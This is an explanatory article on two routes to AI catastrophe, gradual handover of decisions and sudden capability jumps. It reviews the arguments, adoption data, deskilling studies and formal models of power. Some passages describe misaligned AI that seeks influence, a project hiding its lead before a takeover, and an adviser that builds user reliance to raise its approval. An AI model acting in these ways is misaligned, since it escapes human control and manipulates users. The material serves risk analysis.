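# Gradual handover to AI and sudden jumps in capability as routes to catastrophe

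## The argument and its origins

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, and they describe two main ways this might happen. In one, people gradually hand over tasks and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer steer their own societies. In the other, the abilities of AI rise so suddenly that one system, or a few, can overpower everyone else before anyone reacts. The two can also combine, although writers on the subject have often treated them as rival forecasts. If a society has already handed over much of its work to AI, a system that suddenly becomes more capable may already control a great deal of it.

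### Basic concepts

The AI systems in question are software that uses machine learning. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes machine learning as learning from data to build mathematical models that help with real tasks, such as translating a text or predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. This learning produces an AI model. Developers turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools (a web browser, a company's files, a bank account) and letting it work through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A system's capability is what it can do. Handover means giving an AI system a task, a decision or an institution's function that people used to handle.

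Developers train AI systems by trial and error, searching for a model that scores well on some objective, and they can find one without knowing how it produces its behaviour. As Whittlestone and Clarke point out, this leaves them with limited assurance about what the system will do in new situations. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, whether or not it is malicious. For example, a customer-service agent trained on satisfaction scores might learn to talk people out of complaining, which would raise its scores without helping anyone.

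An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but the gradual version of the argument depends more on disempowerment, people's loss of the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They think the loss would be enormous even if daily life got no worse than it is today, because people could no longer direct resources to ends of their own choosing. They also think AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and that people without leverage might in time be unable to secure the necessities of life. This second reason applies even for someone who thinks a pleasant life managed by machines would be no disaster.

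Permanence matters to the definition. A dictatorship that collapses after eighty years is terrible, but people get another chance afterwards.

### Five premises and three routes

The argument has five premises:

1. Competition leads people to hand over more and more tasks and decisions to AI systems.
2. Handover gives AI systems influence that is hard to take back.
3. That influence may not serve people, either because institutions drift away from people's interests or because some AI systems seek influence.
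4. AI capability may rise suddenly.
5. A system that gains from a sudden rise can turn its lead into power before others respond.

The conclusion is that humanity faces a serious risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Because this is a claim about risk, the premises do not need to be certain, and much of the disagreement is about how likely each one is.

Premise 1 rests on ordinary commercial and political pressure. For example, a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a firm that does not. Premise 2 is about what happens afterwards. A person or system has influence to the extent that events depend on what it says or does. A shipping company that lets an AI agent set routes and prices has given that agent influence. After some years, when the human planners have left and every competitor has made the same change, taking the work back would be slow and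 expensive. At that point nothing has gone wrong, and the agent may be doing the job very well.

Premise 3 introduces the harm, and it has two versions that need separate evidence. In the first, institutions might gradually stop serving people well. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers, and that reason weakens as AI systems take over the work. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. The second version requires AI systems that seek influence, which means they act in ways that tend to preserve or expand their own influence, whatever their final goal.

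One can accept premise 4 and reject premise 5. Power is the ability to bring about an outcome even when others oppose it. A lab's new model might be far better than any rival at science and programming without giving anyone command over factories, armies or courts.

The premises support three routes to the conclusion. Premises 1 to 3 alone give a gradual route, without any jump in capability. Premises 4 and 5 give a sudden route if the system that pulls ahead is misaligned, and this could begin in a single laboratory even if the world has handed over almost nothing to AI. The combined route uses all five premises, so it can rely on weaker versions of each. Handover need not go far enough to end human control by itself, and the jump need not be large enough for a system to defeat the whole world starting from nothing.

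An objection to one route therefore may not apply to another. Evidence that AI will keep improving smoothly counts against the sudden and combined routes but not the gradual one. If firms and governments keep people in charge of important decisions, the gradual route fails, but the sudden one remains possible. Reliable methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove the misaligned system that the sudden route depends on, but institutions could still gradually hand control to AI.

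Whittlestone and Clarke give a shorter version with two assumptions: that AI will become capable enough for people to want to automate most economic tasks, and that, despite their best efforts, people may not understand the systems well enough to be sure they are fully aligned. Loss of control could then come "gradually or suddenly", depending on the pace and shape of AI progress. They suspect that the gradual form is more plausible, with people realising what has happened only when society depends on AI almost entirely. Their assumptions do not cover premise 5, which the sudden route requires.

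### Where the argument came from

The part of the argument about sudden jumps in capability is much older than the part about gradual handover. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, sketched it in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could end in utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In Good's account the handover comes after the explosion, whereas in the five premises it comes before.

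Later writers usually quote Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The idea gave premise 4 a mechanism. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper was hardly an alarm, since its abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

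Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the reasoning in explicit steps: AI at human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step depends on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, and Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as possible obstacles. Chalmers also notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The failure of that forecast is evidence against Good's sense of timing more than against the mechanism.

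In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. They later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson took Yudkowsky to be claiming that a single AI might go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, and estimated that its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. He found nothing like this in economic history, where useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep itself secure for two years, with difficulty. So premise 5 depends on concealment as well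 as speed, and a slower rise requires longer concealment.

In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson granted that there was a small chance of it and that somebody should be working on it. The scenario is the purest form of the sudden route, because society at large has handed nothing over to the machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into a systematic case in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. Once the system does most of that work itself, effort could increase sharply, and a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. Bostrom adds that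 almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that a wide variety of final goals make self-preservation and acquiring resources useful. Together these claims give a reason to expect that the leading system might be dangerous, whereas Good had left that to depend largely on the choice of its aims. Brundage was persuaded that the risk deserved serious research, but thought that the book "hardly settles" whether an intelligence explosion and a takeover would be rapid.

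Bostrom also named the lead that premise 5 requires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to such an advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He imagined a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% after an abrupt change in what those resources are worth. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional in this respect. On that view, premise 5 has little force unless premise 4 is true.

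Five years later, Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that failure would probably not match the stereotype of a powerful AI taking its creators by surprise. The essay placed the danger in an economy full of AI systems rather than in a laboratory, with people gradually losing control and a breakdown possibly following. It combined premises 1 to 3 into a separate route to catastrophe. Christiano still called fast progress a risk factor, and conceded that with a fast enough takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) events would look more like the stereotype, because AI would have less time to spread through society first. This matters for the combined route, which requires a good deal of handover before the jump.

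Christiano's sudden breakdown resembles the combined route, but it is set off by a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack and doesn't require a jump in capability. Wei Dai's reply to the essay came closer. In one of Dai's scenarios, some countries let a single AI control their whole economy to stay competitive, and that AI eventually gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Dai also thought the original stereotype was still quite plausible, for instance if large amounts of computer hardware were already available when researchers found the last missing idea.

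In a 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues gave the gradual route its present name, gradual disempowerment. In their account, it requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power, and aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

By 2026 researchers could look for current evidence on both routes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of a possible jump. Participants in an expert workshop they describe, held in July 2025, broadly agreed that the leading companies were already using their own systems to speed up this research, but disagreed sharply about whether doing so risked an acceleration that would be hard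 to control. On gradual handover, the study finds that AI systems are increasingly used in critical infrastructure, including search engines, logistics and national security.

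## Handing tasks and decisions to AI systems

Premise 1 is that competition leads people to hand over more and more tasks and decisions to AI systems. Testing it requires a way to tell large handovers from small ones. A company that lets an AI system type up its invoices has handed over much less than one that lets an AI system choose its suppliers.

### Three levels of handover

A person can hand an AI system the execution of a task, which means carrying out what someone else has chosen. A person can also hand over planning, which means deciding what to do, or authority, which means the system's decisions take effect without anyone approving them.

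An aircraft's autopilot mostly carries out the pilots' decisions. The pilots choose the route and set a height and heading, which the autopilot maintains. The pilots can also switch it off.

A coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, can operate at any of these levels. If a programmer asks it to add a particular button to a web page, the agent only decides how to do it. If the programmer asks it to make the page easier to use, the agent also decides what to change, so it does part of the planning. It has authority if it can publish the new page to customers without human review.

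People who use a personal agent to spend their money give it authority early. In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had Claude buy, sell and negotiate on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office. An agent can hardly negotiate if it has to ask its user about every offer, so users have a reason to let it close deals. Users who grant this authority can still keep control, because they can set a spending limit or cancel the card.

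The levels do not have to come in order. A spam filter has authority over which messages reach a person, but it does no planning. An AI adviser does most of the planning for a chief executive who always follows its recommendations, but it has no authority (whether it has power is a separate question).

### What pushes people to hand over more

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives for adopting AI across the economy.

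Competition between firms is the most direct pressure to hand decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that keeps strict human oversight could fall so far behind that it fails. The pressure is to hand over authority as well as execution, because waiting for human approval slows the firm down. But a firm gains from removing approval only if the delay loses it more money than the mistakes that approval prevents. That may well be true for an online shop adjusting its prices, but a hospital or a bank could lose far more from one bad decision than it would save in a year of faster ones.

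AI labour is also easy to copy. A firm that wants a hundred more tax accountants has to find people with years of training. If it has an AI system that is good enough at tax, it can run a hundred more copies day and night, paying only for the computing. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour firms that can grow this way over firms that depend on people.

Lighter regulation widens the cost difference between human workers and AI systems. Employers have to respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for their staff, while few equivalent costs apply to an AI system. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues called this a regulatory vacuum, which is too strong for some lines of work. Medical software, for instance, usually needs approval as a medical device, although the gap in taxes and contributions remains.

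The last pressure can begin before AI is able to do the job. When people expect a task to be automated, firms have less reason to train staff for it and students have less reason to learn it. Fewer people can then do the work, so employers need AI more. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Some heavy users of AI already expect such automation. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage in May and June 2026, and more than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year. A manager who believes that has little reason to take on trainees, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

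Competition does not explain every handover. In research on conversations that might weaken people's agency, Anthropic found that the typical case is a person who repeatedly asks Claude for guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions. Such conversations are rare but becoming more common. Users tend to rate them well at the time, but badly when they seem to have acted on the advice. Competitive pressure isn't forcing these people to ask, so Premise 1 may leave out a cause of handover that would persist even if firms stopped competing over AI.

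### How far handover had gone by 2026

The most detailed evidence on how people and AI systems divide decisions comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, classified each meaningful decision as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

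A typical instruction led Claude to take about ten actions, such as reading files, editing code or running commands, and occasionally more than a hundred. Experts in the subject handed over the most work per instruction, with each instruction leading to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices. So at this level, handing over more work does not seem to be a sign that people have stopped understanding it. The kind of work they handed over also changed during the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring running systems, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a live system can do harm immediately, before people have the time to find it that they would have with a draft.

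The 70% figure probably overstates how much planning people keep. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, and those are the ones where people have handed over most. The researchers also could not tell whether anyone went on to use the code. And the company was studying its own product, with its own model as the judge. (Inside AI companies, handover bears on premise 4 too, because the work in question includes improving AI.)

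Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a group at Stanford University, looked beyond programming in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled from its consumer chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026 to assess how much was at stake in people's tasks. They called a task consequential if it affected outsiders, was difficult to undo, or could do a lot of damage inside an organisation, and high-stakes if it was irreversible or if errors could have severe public, financial or legal consequences. These two groups made up 56% of the conversations that contained a task to classify. Anthropic described this as over half of Claude conversations when it announced the results in August 2026, but the share of all conversations is about 37%, because 34% contained no such task.

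People bring a lot of serious work to chatbots, but asking for help with a contract is different from letting the chatbot sign it. Shao and colleagues judged that the person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, and that the AI worked largely or wholly by itself in 18%. The AI worked by itself most often in routine production. It did so in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. People were handing over the execution of important work but mostly doing the planning themselves.

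How people used Claude's answers is harder to interpret. The share of conversations in which they used the output unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. But substantial reworking peaked at 60% for consequential tasks and fell to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people just asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. A more hopeful interpretation is that people who ask for explanations are also checking the work, as when someone asks what a clause means before signing. The data can't distinguish between the two interpretations.

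These percentages depend on an AI model's judgement. For each question the model had to answer, the researchers compared its labels with their own on ten public conversations. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until the labels matched every time. Full agreement on the ten examples used for the rewording is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for a quarter of a million other conversations. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns against treating descriptions of this kind as objective measurements rather than Claude's interpretations. The sample also excluded business customers and agents such as Claude Code, so it is missing the firms that face competitive pressure and the products built for delegation.

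The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular series on how people use Claude, compares similar work done in different products. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from one to five, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat product and Cowork, an agent for general office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code. A difference remained when the same model did the work in both places, so a more capable model cannot fully explain it. Claude Code may attract people who like to delegate, but people may also hand over planning when they change tools, without deciding to trust AI more.

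### Slow adoption in organisations

Most firms have not gone nearly this far. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI at all from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. Larger firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper based on the same survey, puts the share at 18% of firms, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it reaches 50% to 60%. Most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly, with 57% applying it in three business functions or fewer.

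Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that had adopted AI at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work. The figures differ partly because most firms are small, so counting firms gives little weight to the firms where most people work. Some employees may also use AI that their employer has not formally adopted.

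Allen reports that adoption by firms grew quickly from this low base, rising 68% in the year to September 2025. Later figures are not directly comparable, because the Census Bureau changed its question that November from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched those plans. Although this covers only one period, it makes firms' modest expectations for 2026 more believable.

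Agents have spread more slowly than chatbots, even among people whose work suits agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March of that year and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

This evidence counts against a strong form of premise 1, in which competition is already forcing AI on everyone, because about four in five American firms were still operating without it. The evidence counts less against the premise as a forecast, since Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as AI systems improve, and adoption is highest among the large firms whose choices affect the most people. The surveys cannot show how far authority has moved in either direction, because they count a firm that uses AI to write advertisements the same as one that lets it set every price.

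### Why handover can be hard to undo

A slow handover is more worrying if people can't easily reverse it. According to premise 2, they often can't, partly because they lose the skills they stop using.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, first set out this problem, mainly for factories and power plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may have lost them after years of watching a screen. The operator also has to take over when the process is behaving oddly and the job demands more skill than usual. Practical knowledge of a process comes largely from running it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

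Keeping a person on to supervise does not solve the problem either. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little was happening on it. More fundamentally, if a firm installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge which of its decisions to accept. A rule that a person must approve every decision could then leave that person with authority on paper and very little ability to use it.

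There is little evidence that relying on modern AI erodes people's skills, and most of it concerns colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence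 interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill caused the drop. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might have caused the drop. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that an unusually good period may simply have ended.

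In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, which is also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the software helps at all, something other than its absence was probably lowering detection. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes over time are an unlikely explanation because experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months, but that is also a reason to doubt that those doctors lost skill to AI. They propose that doctors who are used to having help become less motivated and less focused, but lost focus should return sooner than lost skill.

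*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. A larger Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. In that trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after it was removed, but the difference between before and after almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each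 examination. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

The trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. The experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

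Colonoscopy is also among the easiest handovers to reverse. The doctors kept their jobs and still did the whole examination themselves, and the software could be switched off. A company that has dismissed its planners has to find new ones, and if students stopped training for that work ten years earlier, there may be few to hire. Supervising the AI also requires people who know the work. In Anthropic's coding study, sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the person seemed to be a novice and 28% to 33% of the time at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and everyone else 5% to 7%. Most of the benefit of expertise came with a working grasp of the subject, so an organisation might not need many experts in the old work, but it would need people who had practised it.

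Redesigned processes may be harder still to undo. Bainbridge noted that if people are to keep track of a computer's decisions, it must use methods and a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. Suppose a retailer has rebuilt its business around an AI system that revises a million prices an hour. Bringing back the old pricing team would not be enough, because no team could work at that pace, and the retailer would also have to redesign its ordering and deliveries. If the cost of reorganising is one reason firms adopt AI slowly, it should also make them slow to go back. Some processes also can't stop while people relearn them. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which can't be shut down and so has to be kept stable.

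Bainbridge proposed remedies such as giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or regular practice on a simulator. Operators need more practice as automation improves, because when a system almost never fails, they get almost no experience of taking over. A firm that follows this advice pays to maintain skills it hopes never to use, and a competitor can undercut it by skipping the practice.

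## Influence, power and control

Lost skills and redesigned processes can make a handover hard to reverse, as premise 2 requires. Under that premise, handover also gives AI systems influence. A system can influence many decisions without being able to overrule anyone. Even where people have the right to overrule a system, they may be unable to use it.

### How the three notions come apart

A system has influence when events depend on what it says or does, but it has power only if it can prevail over opposition. People control the system if they can correct it, or take back what they gave it, when they want to.

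Suppose 200 people apply for a job and an AI system picks the ten applications that a recruiter will read. The recruiter makes the final choice, but only from those ten, so a small change in the ranking could produce a different hire. The system has a lot of influence but no power, because it can't stop a recruiter who distrusts the shortlist from reading the other applications. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by the company executive Tony Bader, uses a similar case to argue that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. Bader adds that challenging the system takes extra work, so people facing a deadline get used to accepting its recommendation.

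Now suppose the firm receives 20,000 applications for each job and has dismissed most of its recruiters. Nobody can read the applications the system rejects. The firm has lost much of its control, although the system still has no power and could not stop anyone from switching it off. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a system that never resists anyone.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes power over people as the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, whether or not anyone exercises it. An AI system that ran a country's payments, and could freeze any account before anyone intervened, would have this kind of power even if it never froze one. Bales does not think power over others is always harmful. A good basketball coach, for example, has it with the team's consent. Such power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because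 the holder can ignore the interests of the people subject to it.

Bales also mentions that one way to exercise power is to shape what people believe and want. This is awkward for a definition of power based on opposition, because an adviser that persuaded everyone would never face any, and so might seem to have only influence rather than power.

### The dispute over the monarchy

British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has only formal authority and cannot set the rates or decide how to spend the money. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, used this example in an online exchange about whether the people who lead governments and companies could lose control of them in the same way.

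The exchange began with *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, who described them as very rough. Davidson accepted that most citizens might lose influence, but saw little reason to expect the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies, provided their AI systems were aligned. These people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to coordinate. Davidson guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI were about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

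Kulveit asked why formal power should keep translating into real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, descends from organisations that collected customs in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say in what they collected and could use the revenue himself. It still acts in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer has that say. Kulveit expects AI systems in a government to serve the institution they work for more than the person who nominally leads it. Davidson asked why leaders would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

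Another participant objected to the history. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, the American colonies rebelled over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked, because they knew what might happen if they refused. The AI equivalent would then be systems overthrowing some governments by force while others surrendered, which is close to the traditional picture of a takeover. *Charles I*, a history paper from the University of Vermont's online repository, supports the objection with an earlier case. Civil war under King John, who reigned from 1199 to 1216, led to Magna Carta, which ended the king's ability to tax by royal ordinance.

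A further reply questioned how much power medieval kings had. They depended on wealthy nobles, who put up with a king partly because his court could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. When kings tried to acquire the absolute power they had long claimed, they undermined the reason for having a king.

The two readings have different implications for AI. If Kulveit is right, keeping a person at the head of an institution offers little protection, since decisions can move elsewhere while the office and its ceremonies stay the same, and no single event would alert people to the change. If the critics are right, formal authority lasts until somebody is willing and able to take it by force. The danger would then come mainly from AI systems that seek influence, or from people using AI to seize power, and others would be more likely to notice it in advance.

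The critics better explain how kings lost control of taxation. Kulveit's reading fits the later period better, when the Crown's remaining powers passed to ministers with little fighting, though the memory of earlier revolts may explain why there was so little. But kings lost their powers to rivals who wanted those powers and would have fought to keep them. The firm that cannot do without its ranking software became dependent on it without facing such a rival, so the history of the monarchy is not much of a guide to the firm's situation.

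The participant who listed the revolts said power could also be given up peacefully. Aristocrats read Voltaire and other writers who argued for limits on their power, and some sincerely changed their minds. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade people to give up authority. The participant doubted that this would happen against people's interests, because those who wanted to keep their authority could also pay for AI-written arguments, and might need only a small share of the resources to make those arguments just as engaging.

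### Power as what an agent could obtain

To compare how much power an agent has in different positions, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with nearly anything they might want. The measure takes many possible goals, works out how well the agent could do at each one from its present position, and averages the results:

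POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over goals R drawn from D, of [V(s) − R(s)]

s is the agent's present situation. R is one possible goal, written as a rule that scores every situation, and R(s) is the score for s. D assigns a probability to each goal under consideration. V(s) is the highest total score under R that the agent could collect from s onwards. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters, so a point one step from now is worth γ times a point now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the score for the starting situation, which the agent can't affect. The factor (1 − γ) / γ converts the total into a typical score per step.

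Suppose each situation's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off stays in one situation forever. A random score averages 1/2, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. An agent that is still running might be able to move to either of two situations and stay there. It would choose whichever scored higher under its goal, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With nine situations to choose from, its POWER would be 9/10.

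The measure also applies to people. The firm that dismissed its recruiters now has fewer options, so its POWER has fallen, even though the ranking system has gained none.

The answer depends heavily on D. Turner and colleagues point out that a switched-off agent has the most POWER possible if the only goal in D is to be switched off. They therefore prove results that hold for most choices of D, and use them to argue that most goals favour seeking power, which is a further claim about how AI systems would behave. The measure also treats other people as part of the agent's surroundings, so it captures their opposition only if the modeller has described how they would fight back.

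### Influence that grows with use

People are free to ignore an AI system that can only give advice, so such a system seems easy to control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies what happens to that freedom over a long relationship. In one example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

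Oberman's model tracks a single number, ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round of conversation, the person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Then ε changes:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's latest message builds new reliance. η is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or engaging one. The term (1 − ε) is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly as that share shrinks. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.02 and η is 0.1, the next value of ε is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.276. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, ε levels off at about 0.83.

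Oberman defines the person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. In his simplest case, the person chooses in every round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0, and would always choose the hard task if left alone. An adviser can push for the easy one. When ε is 0.276, the person can guarantee an average of only 0.724 per round. The adviser's influence reduces the person's power, even though nobody has forced the person to do anything.

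Whether an adviser would build reliance on purpose depends on how its developers reward it. Suppose they reward it for users' approval, and users who rely on it more also approve of it more. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which in this example adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, opening with this message adds about 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does better not to send it. If the developers lengthen the session to 16 rounds and change nothing else, the gain rises to about 0.102, and the adviser's best strategy is to send it.

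A safety check at launch is therefore weak evidence about later control, because even if it finds that ε is low, the adviser's messages can raise ε afterwards. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on ε would limit how far the person's guarantee can fall, as long as the conversation cannot change the cap. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed, such as advice to sell a house.

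The model contains no data about people, and it makes advice look worse than it is by assuming that people who don't follow advice ignore it completely. A real driver who sees a recommended detour might guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third road, and advice that can be used this way leaves people better able to get what they want. The model also leaves out skill loss, which would make things worse for them. Its most important assumption is that people give higher approval as they come to rely on an adviser, and there is some evidence on this.

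### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might ask an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express what they think, they have acted against their values, even though they understood the facts and could have written it themselves.

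A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. An AI model rated each form of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 0.5% of the sample for beliefs, 0.5% for value judgements and 0.9% for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential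 of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

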